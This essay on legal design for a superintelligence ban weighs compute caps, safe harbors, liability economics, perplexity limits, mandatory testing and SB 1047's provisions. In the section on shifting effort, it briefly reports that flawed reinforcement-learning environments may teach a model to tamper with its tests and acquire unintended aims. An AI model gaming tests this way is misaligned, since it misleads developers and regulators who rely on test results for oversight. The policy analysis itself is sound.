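Developers can choose among many levels of ambition, and a riskier project is usually more likely to lead to liability. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a company that must decide how much risk to take before it knows how much a court will allow.

In their model, *x* is the level of risk, B(x) is the company's benefit and L(x) is the expected harm to everyone else. The best level for society, x\*, is the point where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit. F(x) is the probability that the court will set its standard below *x* and hold the company liable. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its expected profit is

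B(x) − F(x)L(x)

At x\*, a small increase in risk changes that profit at the rate

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

The positive term reflects the chance that the company will escape liability and leave others to bear the added harm, which gives it a reason to take too much risk. The negative term reflects the higher chance of having to pay for all the harm, which gives it a reason to be more cautious. The company will be too cautious if the negative term is larger and not cautious enough if the positive term is larger.

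A numerical example shows that mild vagueness about the legal standard can make a company too cautious, while extreme vagueness can make it take too much risk. Let B(x) = 10x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2, so that the best level of risk is 5. If the company knows that the standard is exactly 5, it chooses 5. If the standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 6, the company chooses about 4.4. If that range widens to between 1 and 9, it chooses about 5.3.

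A ban based on a published set of research tasks is probably closer to the narrow range, because developers can estimate how a court will apply it. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence is closer to the wide range. In the model, the company can pay whatever it owes. A developer with few assets would take more risk than the model predicts in both cases.

The form of the penalty also affects how cautious a company is. Calfee and Craswell considered a rule under which a company pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed. The company then pays almost nothing for a slight violation, so uncertainty can make it too bold but never too cautious.

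Economists have traditionally recommended setting a fixed fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If a forbidden system causes expected harm of 1,000 and the government succeeds in 60% of cases, this formula gives a fine of 1,667. Calfee and Craswell found that the formula is right only when the defendant has just two choices, as in the example of the cautious and ambitious projects. If the developer can adjust a project gradually, the fine should equal the added harm divided by the added chance of punishment. Suppose a slightly bolder version of a project adds 30 to the expected harm and 5 percentage points to the chance of punishment. A fine of 600 would raise the developer's expected payment by 30, so the developer would take the added harm fully into account. A fine of 1,667 would raise the expected payment by 83, so the developer would give up an improvement worth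 50 to it in order to avoid harm of 30. In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), Craswell compared three ways of setting penalties and concluded that the traditional formula generally fails under two of them.

Excessive caution is a smaller problem under a superintelligence ban than in most areas of law. If a developer abandons a harmless coding assistant, its customers lose a useful product that somebody can build later, whereas the harm from a superintelligence might be permanent. A legislature could reasonably set penalties high enough to make developers overcautious, although such penalties only influence developers that can pay them.

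### Why developers may prefer a strict rule to a vague one

The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules versus Standards* that officials decide what a rule requires before people act, and what a standard requires afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but people can find out what it requires more cheaply and are therefore more likely to follow it. Rules are better value when many people face similar decisions. Suppose that working out a good rule costs 50, and that each company spends 1 on lawyers and experts to predict how a court would apply a vague standard. The standard is cheaper for 10 companies, but the rule is much cheaper for 1,000.

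Kaplow distinguishes how complex a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A compute cap is crude because it uses a single number. A legislature could instead announce in advance a more complicated rule that specifies the test tasks, the tools available to the model and the passing score. The objection that a cap permits some dangerous systems and forbids some harmless ones is therefore not an objection to fixed rules in general.

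Companies may accept less favorable rules in exchange for clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, are not surprised that large corporations do this. They argue that greater uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove of what a company has done. It also raises the chance that the company has done far more than the law requires, but that brings no benefit. They add in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that uncertainty harms companies when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement.

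Developers might therefore accept a lower cap in return for a safe harbor. Suppose the lower cap reduces the ambitious project's revenue from 100 to 60 and its chance of producing a forbidden system from 30% to 5%. With a safe harbor, the project is worth 60. The richer developer would accept this deal, because its best option under outcome liability and the original cap is the cautious project, which is worth 20. The public would be worse off, because the chance of a forbidden system would rise from zero to 5%. The poorer developer would have chosen the ambitious project anyway, so the lower cap would reduce the chance from 30% to 5%. But it would refuse the deal if it could, because the ambitious project is worth 64 to it under outcome liability and the original cap.

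### Using regulation and liability together

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It can also be cheaper to administer, because courts usually get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when victims might never sue.

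Developers know more about their frontier AI models than any agency does, which favors liability. But developers could not pay for a catastrophe, and victims might be unable to trace an injury to a particular model, so there is also a case for regulation. Shavell argued that lawmakers should often combine liability and regulation when each has such weaknesses. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that regulators can then set a somewhat looser standard than they would without liability, because liability gives unusually risky companies a reason to take more precautions than the standard requires.

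Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, extended this work to uncertain legal standards. They found that regulation can correct some of the mistakes that uncertain liability causes. In the numerical case above, a regulatory limit of 5 would stop the company that wanted to take a risk of 5.3, but it would not affect the company that had cut its risk to 4.4.

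This research supports keeping some liability for developers under the cap. In both models, a company that meets the regulatory minimum still has to consider how a court might rule. A safe harbor removes that reason to be careful, so a company that would have chosen a risk of 4.4 can take as much risk as the regulation allows.

The research gives much weaker support for a generous cap. Shavell's looser standard relies on liability to influence the riskiest companies, but the developer with only 200 in assets chose the ambitious project despite a 60% chance of liability. If such developers are common, the cap has to provide most of the deterrence.

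### Evidence of clustering at legal thresholds

Economists call a threshold a notch if a small change in behavior causes a large change in legal treatment. A compute cap is a notch, and its size depends on the law's other rules. Suppose the penalty for exceeding the cap is 50, and a developer above the cap also faces a 60% chance of liability for a forbidden system. An ambitious project just above the cap is then worth −40. Moving it just below the cap gains the developer 50 under outcome liability, 95 under a presumption and 140 under a safe harbor. A safe harbor therefore gives developers the strongest reason to stay just below the cap.

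In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied a size threshold in French labor law. Many French regulations begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in French data from 1995 to 2007 the economists found too many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the regulations were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

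Some of that clustering may be due to misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found that it was much weaker in payroll records than in the employee counts that firms report to the tax authorities, which suggests that some firms understate their size. An AI agency that relied on developers' own FLOP totals would face the same risk of underreporting.

*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers adjust fuel-economy ratings very precisely in response to tax thresholds in the United States. The federal gas guzzler tax rises in steps as a car's rating falls. The tax is zero on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. Unusually many ratings were just high enough to qualify for a lower tax, and unusually few fell just short. If carmakers ignored the steps, ratings would end in each decimal about equally often. The environmental benefit is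 tiny, since a car driven 12,000 miles a year saves about 2.4 gallons when its rating rises from 22.4 to 22.5.

Developers can probably adjust training compute at least as precisely, because they can end a run at any point. It is hard to tell from public figures whether they already size models to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A study like those of the French firms and American cars would need accurate totals for many models. Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is only an upper limit, and outside estimates are too rough. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of three, a model listed at 9×10^25 could have used between 3×10^25 and 2.7×10^26.

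Today's incentives to stay below a compute threshold are also much weaker than those under a ban, since a developer that crosses the EU's threshold can keep its model. Developers that ignore a threshold like that might still work hard to stay below one that determines whether they can train at all.

A cap is meant to produce some clustering just below it, since a developer that cuts a run from 2×10^25 to 9.9×10^24 FLOP has done what the legislature asked. The important question is what the developer does with the money it saves.

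### Moving effort to what the limit does not count

A developer that can't use more training compute can spend money on other ways to improve its model. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated this problem for a limit based on pretraining loss instead of compute.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure closely related to loss. Both measure how well a model predicts text, which it reads in short pieces called tokens. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then

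loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions reduce both numbers.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects the next range of perplexity to bring transformative capabilities but does not know what they will be.

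A perplexity limit has an important advantage over a compute cap. A developer that finds a training method three times as efficient can build a better model under a compute cap, but not under a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason.

Kaplan replied on December 4 that companies can manipulate loss, and that a limit based on it would miss progress from reinforcement learning and may push companies toward that method. Some of Anthropic's own models are evidence that loss misses such progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general scale of capability. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least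 it can do, but not the most. A low training compute total is even less informative than loss because it doesn't indicate either one.

凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick.

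Even honest companies can get different average losses for equally good models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50. OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy to adjust for. Training compute is better in this respect, because an operation counts the same at every company.

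Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining could make development more dangerous. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model aims its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. For example, an environment that rewards a model whenever a program passes its tests may teach the model to tamper with the tests.

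A cap on total training compute, like the one in the running case, avoids part of this problem because it includes reinforcement learning. But it gives developers a reason to use their compute on whichever training stage adds the most capability, even if that stage is less safe. It also leaves them free to use more compute when the model runs. A cap on pretraining alone avoids none of the problem. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that companies could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone.

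Companies can also spend a pause looking for better training methods, as Lorica notes in a summary of the exchange. Under a perplexity limit, they could not use these methods to build better pretrained models, so the unused improvements would accumulate. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If methods improved sixfold a year for two years, a company that then broke the limit could immediately use 36 times as much effective compute. So could anyone who stole the methods. Under a compute cap, developers can use each new method immediately, so progress is steadier, but more of it happens while the cap is in force.

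Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that companies could improve the standard after somebody exploits it. The same argument supports using a compute cap to gain time, but not treating developers under the cap as safe.

The three arrangements give developers very different incentives to shift effort to improvements that the compute cap doesn't count. Suppose the developer with the ambitious project can spend 10 on such improvements, which would raise its revenue by 30 and increase the chance that the project produces a forbidden system from 30% to 50%.

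| Arrangement | Value to a developer that can pay 500: before and after | Value to a developer that can pay only 200: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | 100 → 120 | 100 → 120 |
| Presumption of lawfulness | 55 → 45 | 82 → 90 |
| Outcome liability | 10 → −30 | 64 → 60 |

Under a safe harbor, both developers make the improvements and ignore the added danger. Under a presumption, only the poorer one does. Under outcome liability, neither does, because the court considers the finished system regardless of which stage of training made it dangerous.

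Lawmakers could instead count more activities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and disclose how much of it improves AI capabilities. That share would include training, experiments, data generation and the use of AI models for research. In one of their examples, it falls from 66% to 20% under the policy, and 51% of computing goes to serving customers.

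Companies would then have a reason to relabel their work. A team that improves a model's ability to find software bugs could describe the project as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would err toward counting too much in doubtful cases. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify work without intending to deceive, and want them to publish the figures through a channel where misreporting is punished, such as their financial disclosures.

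Westover and Sheffield regard activities that need very little compute as negligible. That may be optimistic, given the earlier finding that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A researcher with an idea for a better training method may need only a few small experiments to confirm it.

### When it pays not to know

Outcome liability discourages developers from shifting their effort, but it can also discourage them from testing their models. If a crime requires knowledge, test results may be the best evidence against the developer. Suppose the chance of liability for a forbidden system is 60% if the developer has tested it and kept using it, but only 20% if the developer never ran a test. A perfectly accurate test costs 5. The developer with the ambitious project, which can pay the full 500, has three options:

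- It can skip the test and use the model, which is worth 100 − 0.30 × 0.20 × 500 = 70.
- It can test the model and use it whatever the result, which is worth 100 − 0.30 × 0.60 × 500 − 5 = 5.
- It can test the model and delete it if it is forbidden, which is worth 0.70 × 100 − 5 = 65.

The developer does slightly better by not testing. The public does much worse, because any forbidden system stays in use.

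A conclusive safe harbor doesn't discourage testing, since test results can't make a protected developer liable. But it also gives the developer no legal reason to act on the results. If the safe harbor expires once the developer learns of a precursor capability, the developer again has a reason not to test.

Legislatures can respond by requiring tests, rewarding developers that report bad results, or treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The table shows how each remedy changes the example. The fine for skipping a required test is 30. The reward lets a developer that reports a forbidden system keep a restricted version worth 40. The rule on deliberate ignorance raises the chance of liability for a developer that doesn't test from 20% to 40%.

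| Rule | Skip the test | Test and stop if the system is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70 | 65 |
| Mandatory testing | 40 | 65 |
| Credit for disclosure | 70 | 77 |
| Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge | 40 | 65 |

Each remedy makes testing the better choice. But the ambitious project is still worth far more than the cautious project's 20, so developers will keep creating forbidden systems and then deleting or restricting them. That is much safer than leaving the systems in use, but someone could steal a copy before the test.

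### Mandatory tests

A duty to report dangerous results is not enough without a duty to test. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Polinsky and Shavell found that companies may investigate their products less when the law requires them to disclose what they find, because they can't keep bad results to themselves as they could if disclosure were voluntary.

A legislature could schedule the tests by training compute, for example one after every 10^24 FLOP. The developer in the running case would then have tested seven checkpoints before the finished model. It could not plausibly claim that the model's research ability came as a complete surprise, unless that ability appeared very late.

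The developer could still run weak tests by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Outside evaluators would reduce this risk, especially if an agency chose them and the developer could not replace them after a bad result. They would also make testing more expensive, so a legislature might exempt very small models unless an employee or customer reports a warning sign.

### Credit for developers that report

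American environmental law offers a model for rewarding disclosure. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. It generally has to report the violation within 21 days and correct it promptly. A company that meets the other conditions but did not find the violation through an audit can have that part of the penalty reduced by 75%. In both cases the EPA can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law.

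An AI agency could similarly waive fines for a developer that reports a precursor capability, but require the developer to give up the model and any profits from it. If developers could report a forbidden system and keep all the revenue, they would have a reason to build one.

The agency should also reward results rather than procedures. Krawiec, a legal scholar, examined American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program. She found little evidence that such programs prevent misconduct, and growing evidence that they largely serve to make companies look compliant. A developer should therefore get credit for giving the agency a dangerous test result rather than for merely employing a safety team.

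### Deliberate ignorance

Courts can already treat some defendants who avoided the truth as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a patented deep fryer. The company hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company met both requirements.

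A manager who reads in staff messages that the model now does most of their research, and then cancels a planned evaluation, would probably meet this test. A small developer that never thought of testing for research ability would not, because the Court distinguished willful blindness from negligence. Prosecutors would also need evidence of what the manager believed, which gives careful companies a reason to discuss warning signs by phone rather than in writing.

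A more reliable solution is civil liability that does not depend on what the developer knew. If the chance of liability is 60% whether or not the developer tests, skipping the test is worth only 10, compared with 65 for testing and stopping. But if the developer can pay only 200, skipping the test is worth 64, so it has almost no reason to test unless the law requires it.

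## Rules that combine the three arrangements

A law that requires tests must also specify what happens to a developer that reports a bad result. The result has no legal effect under a pure safe harbor, while pure outcome liability makes it the government's best evidence against the developer. A legislature can avoid both problems by combining parts of the three arrangements. It could let a regulator withdraw the safe harbor, treat systems that perform like those above the cap as if they exceeded it, protect only developers that test and then stop if the result is bad, or bar punishment but still allow an order to halt.

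### A safe harbor the regulator can withdraw

The European Union has a withdrawable safe harbor for distribution agreements. EU competition law forbids agreements that restrict competition unless they meet four conditions, which include improving production or distribution and giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. For example, a bicycle maker might get a chain of shops to agree not to sell rival bicycles for three years. The agreement would keep competitors out of the shops, but it might also give the maker a reason to train the shops' mechanics. Deciding which effect matters more would take a lot of economic evidence.

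The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022) spares most companies from doing that work. It exempts the agreement if the maker has at most 30% of the market in which it sells and the shops have at most 30% of the market in which they buy. Companies above 30% lose the exemption, but the law doesn't presume their agreement is illegal.

The Commission can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement that does too much harm. To do so, it has to prove that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions. Without the exemption, the companies would have to prove that they meet the conditions. In its guidelines on an earlier version of the rule, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *EU Competition Law*, the Commission calls the exemption a safe harbor but also says that it creates a "presumption of legality". Both descriptions are partly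 right, because the exemption is conclusive until the Commission withdraws it.

According to the guidelines on legalguide.ie, an agreement stays exempt until the withdrawal takes effect, so the bicycle maker would not owe a fine for the earlier years.

A superintelligence ban could treat a developer that stays within 10^25 FLOP as compliant until an agency issues an order that names the system, gives the evidence of a precursor capability and sets the date on which protection ends. In the running example, the training run and any use of the model before that date would stay protected, but using the model after that date would violate the ban. A rebuttable presumption offers less security, since a court that finds it rebutted can hold the developer liable for what it has already done.

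Some restrictions never qualify for the EU exemption, such as a maker's demand that shops charge a minimum price. An AI law could similarly refuse protection from the start to a developer that set out to automate AI research or hid its test results. The Commission can also stop applying the exemption across a whole market when similar agreements cover more than half of it. A similar power would be useful for AI if somebody published a training method that produced a precursor capability with 5×10^24 FLOP. The agency could then withdraw the safe harbor from every run that used the method instead of pursuing developers one by one.

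The EU's grace period would be a mistake in an AI law. It lets a company whose market share rises above 30% keep its exemption for the next two calendar years. That is reasonable for a bicycle maker, whose share may rise because a rival closes, but a training run passes a compute cap only if the developer keeps training.

An AI agency would also have to act much faster than a competition authority, because people can copy a model's files in hours. The statute could let the agency suspend protection for 30 days based on one credible test, and require a hearing before the agency withdraws protection permanently.

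The main weakness of this design is that a developer risks losing only its model. Even if the agency withdrew protection from every forbidden system before the system earned anything, the ambitious project in the earlier payoff example would still be worth 70, compared with 20 for the cautious one. The developer also has little reason to tell the agency what its tests show.

### A cap that also covers equivalent systems

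A legislature can reduce its reliance on individual orders with an equivalence clause, which applies the cap's rules to any system that performs like one trained above the cap. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 had such a clause. The bill would have put safety duties on developers of "covered models" but would not have banned any level of capability.

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations if the number was large enough that people could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as one trained above that threshold in 2024. The comparison would use benchmarks commonly applied to the best general models.

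*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its first hearing on the bill, reports that the clause responded to concerns that more efficient training would soon make the 10^26 figure inadequate. Because the clause fixed the level of performance, the compute needed to reach it would fall as training became more efficient, without any amendment. After two years, about 2.8×10^24 operations would be enough if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and about 1.1×10^25 if it improved threefold. A developer that used 8×10^24 operations in 2026 would therefore be covered at the sixfold rate but not at the threefold rate.

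The committee complained that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones. A developer would also have had to predict whether its model would match one that nobody had trained. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce said there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and objected that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The complaint about uncertainty was fair. But the prediction supports including some kind of equivalence clause, since a number alone becomes outdated faster. Such a clause only partly answers the objection about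 small models, because a general benchmark can miss a model with one dangerous skill.

By June 5, 2024, the California Legislature had replaced the equivalence clause with a cost test. A model was now covered only if its training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute at average cloud prices. Developers could work this out before training. The amount of compute that triggered the law would have fallen under the equivalence clause as algorithms improved, but under the cost test it could rise as chips got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and the price then halved, a run would need more than 2×10^26 operations to be covered.

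Inside Global Tech reports that the version the legislature passed let a state agency adjust the compute threshold after January 1, 2027, but not the $100 million figure, which would follow inflation. So Weil and colleagues' remark that the final bill allowed adjustments only for inflation is true of the dollar figure but not of the compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) notes that his concerns included which models the bill covered.

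A superintelligence ban could include a clearer equivalence clause. The agency would publish a set of tests and a reference score, and the law would treat the developer of any system that reached the score as having exceeded the cap. The tests should cover the listed precursor capabilities as well as general skills.

The drafters would also have to choose between actual and expected performance. SB 1047 used the performance that people could "reasonably" expect of a model with that much compute, so a model that did unexpectedly well might have escaped the clause. A test of actual performance would cover that model, but the developer can't know the result before training. A sensible compromise would base orders to stop on actual performance, and punishment on what the developer could reasonably have expected.

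### Protection for developers that test, report and stop

A developer can follow a list of steps even when it can't predict what its model will do. The legislature could therefore protect developers who stay under the cap only if they also test for precursor capabilities, stop when they find one, and report it.

SB 1047's limited duty exemption worked partly like this, although it applied to models above the threshold. In the April version, a developer could claim the exemption before training if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications.

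The bill offered a fairly simple way to qualify. The new model had to score lower than an existing model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be either exempt or a model outside the bill's scope that clearly had no hazardous capability. The developer then certified its reasons to a state agency under penalty of perjury, but did not have to wait for the agency's approval.

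The developer claimed the exemption before the model existed, so the claim could turn out to be wrong. The bill treated a developer that had made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model. The developer could resume operating the model once it met the duties for models without an exemption, such as protecting the files from theft, being able to shut down every copy and following a written safety protocol.

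The bill did not extend this protection to careless developers. It treated an exemption as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified it.

The exemption was eventually removed. In June the legislature replaced the duty to exclude the possibility of danger with a duty to "provide reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean certainty. A later California Assembly analysis lists eliminating the exemption among a committee's proposed amendments. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the removal made the bill more costly without improving safety. This seems right for large models that are plainly weak, because their developers would have had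 to follow rules meant for the strongest models. It is less clear for borderline models, where the exemption relied on a company's own judgment.

A superintelligence ban could protect a developer from liability for a training run under the cap if it does all of the following:

- It tests for every listed precursor capability after each 10^24 FLOP and again when training ends.
- It stops training and using the model as soon as a test is positive.
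- It reports the result within 72 hours.
- It secures the files and does not resume without the agency's permission.

The 72 hours come from a different part of SB 1047, which gave developers that long to report a safety incident after learning of it. The 30-day deadline for good-faith errors ran from the end of training, so a developer that discovered its mistake on day 40 would have missed the deadline even if it reported the mistake immediately.

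This design gives developers a strong reason to test, since they have no protection otherwise. It will also interrupt many harmless runs. The developer in the running case would test eight times in all. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

The true figure would probably be lower, because successive versions of a model tend to get similar results. Still, if the developer rents 4,200 chips at $2 an hour each, every week of waiting for a second test costs about $1.4 million. The agency could reduce this cost by answering quickly, or by letting training continue in a secured facility while it repeats the test.

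The conditions should tolerate small mistakes. If a developer stops using the model at once but reports after 80 hours instead of 72, a fine would be enough. Taking away all its protection would be harsh and would give it a reason not to report at all. But a developer that keeps using the model for those 80 hours has broken the most important condition and should lose its protection.

### No punishment, but always an order to halt

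The legislature could also make protection depend on the legal consequence rather than on the developer's conduct. Under a rule of split consequences, staying within the cap protects a developer from criminal punishment for the training run but not from an order to halt.

This would take two provisions. One would bar any conviction under the superintelligence ban for training a system with 10^25 FLOP or less. The other would state that nothing in the law limits the agency's power to make a developer stop training, stop running or delete a system with a precursor capability. Without the second provision, the developer could argue that an act it cannot be punished for must be lawful, and that the agency therefore has no right to stop it.

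SB 1047 also set different conditions for different consequences, but in nearly the opposite way. In the April version, a court could order a developer to delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A fine required neither, and could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer whose model cost $100 million could therefore owe $10 million and keep the model if the danger was serious but not imminent.

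That is a poor arrangement for a superintelligence ban, because automated AI research is dangerous for what the model may later help build. An order to halt should require only good evidence of a precursor capability, and a prison sentence should require much more.

Split consequences would answer part of the fair-notice objection to S. 5493. An engineer who worked on a run of 8×10^24 FLOP would know in advance that the run itself could not lead to prison, but not whether the company could keep the model.

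The bar on punishment must cover only training. If it also covered use, a developer could learn that its model automates AI research, tell nobody and run it for a year without risking prison. Concealing a positive test result and disobeying an order to halt should both remain crimes. The statute must also address damages, which are neither punishment nor an order to halt. It could leave them to the ordinary negligence rule, under which compliance with the cap is evidence of care but not proof of it.

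### Four cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. Each of the following assumes a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

In the first case, a developer discovers an unusually efficient training method and uses 8×10^24 FLOP. Tests after training show that the model can do most of the laboratory's research. This is the running case, with the efficient method added to explain the model's unexpected capability.

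In the second, a developer trains a harmless model with 8×10^24 FLOP and publishes its files. Another company fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP, connects it to research software and gives it the same ability.

In the third, a developer tests a model after 5×10^24 FLOP, finds that it can already do most of the laboratory's research, stops at once and reports the result.

In the fourth, a weather service trains a forecasting model with 2×10^25 FLOP. The model predicts storms very well and can do nothing else.

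The presumption in the table works in both directions, so the law presumes that systems under the cap are lawful and that systems above it are unlawful.

| Arrangement | Efficiency discovery | Ability added by a third party | Developer stops mid-training | Weather model above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Protected, even if the developer keeps using the model | Both companies are protected, because the combined total is under the cap | Protected, but continuing up to the cap would be protected too | Illegal, because only the FLOP count matters |
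| Rebuttable presumption | Strong tests rebut it, and liability can extend to the training run | Tests rebut it for the modified model but not for the original | The tests can rebut it, and stopping does not restore it | Legal if the developer proves that the model lacks dangerous abilities |
| Residual outcome liability | Liable for the system, though prison normally requires knowledge or recklessness | The third party is liable, and the developer may be if it should have foreseen the change | Liable for what it has already built, though stopping is evidence against a guilty state of mind | Illegal, because the cap applies separately |
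| Withdrawable safe harbor | Protected until the agency acts, after which the developer must stop using the model | The agency can withdraw protection from the modified copies it finds | Protected for the run so far, and the agency can prevent it from resuming | Legal only if the law copies the EU and judges systems above the line individually |
| Equivalence clause | Counts as above the cap if the model reaches the reference score | The modified model counts as above the cap, but the original does not | The unfinished model counts as above the cap despite the decision to stop | Illegal, because the clause extends the cap without making exceptions |
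| Conditional protection | Protected if the developer stops and reports when it gets the results | The developer is protected if it tested likely modifications, and the third party must meet the conditions itself | Protected, because the developer did what the law asks | Illegal unless the law adds an exemption like SB 1047's |
| Split consequences | No prison for training, but the agency can order the developer to turn the model off | No prison for training by either company, but the agency can order anyone with a copy to stop | No prison, and an order can secure or delete the unfinished model | Punishable, because the developer exceeded the cap |

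### Surprises and early stops

Conditional protection and split consequences both deal well with the efficiency discovery. The developer escapes punishment for something it could not foresee, and the dangerous model goes out of use. Conditional protection has the advantage that the developer tells the agency about the model. Under split consequences alone, the agency can issue an order but may never learn that it needs to.

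Other developers can use the newly discovered method too, and an order against one model does not cover theirs. An equivalence clause applies automatically to everyone whose model reaches the reference score, and a regulator with the EU's market-wide power could withdraw the safe harbor from all training runs that use the method. Neither measure requires the legislature to lower the cap for harmless models trained in the usual way.

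A law is badly designed if it treats the developer that stops halfway like one that carried on, because stopping is as much as anyone could ask. The pure safe harbor makes this mistake by protecting both. Outcome liability can make it by holding both liable, as can an equivalence clause on its own. S. 5493 has a similar problem. Reason reports that its precursor ban also covers possession, so a developer that stopped training but kept the unfinished model would still violate it. The developer might have to delete the model at once, which would also destroy the best evidence of how the capability arose. A better rule would let the developer keep the files offline briefly while the agency examines them.

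### Changes made after release

None of the designs deals well with the published model. The agency can send an order to the company that modified it, but thousands of people may have the original and could repeat the modification. Protection is most useful before release, when one developer still controls every copy.

Early drafts of SB 1047 took this approach. They counted a model as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. They defined later modifications to include further training, giving the model new tools, and removing its safeguards. Sanders and Casar's summary similarly included systems that someone could "easily" modify.

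The June version of SB 1047 added a rule that a fine-tuned model counted as a new model, rather than a derivative of the original, if its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 2×10^24 FLOP. The third party in the example used a twentieth of that, so its version would remain a derivative.

This is a clear line, but it seems a poor way to divide responsibility under a superintelligence ban, because a small amount of well-chosen training can add a dangerous ability, while a large amount of ordinary training may add none. A conditional rule could instead protect the original developer if, before release, it hired capable outsiders to try to produce each precursor capability and they failed. A company that later succeeded would be responsible for its own version. The original developer would have to pay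 for a serious attempt, but would not have to predict every method that people might invent later, which is impossible.

### Harmless systems above the cap

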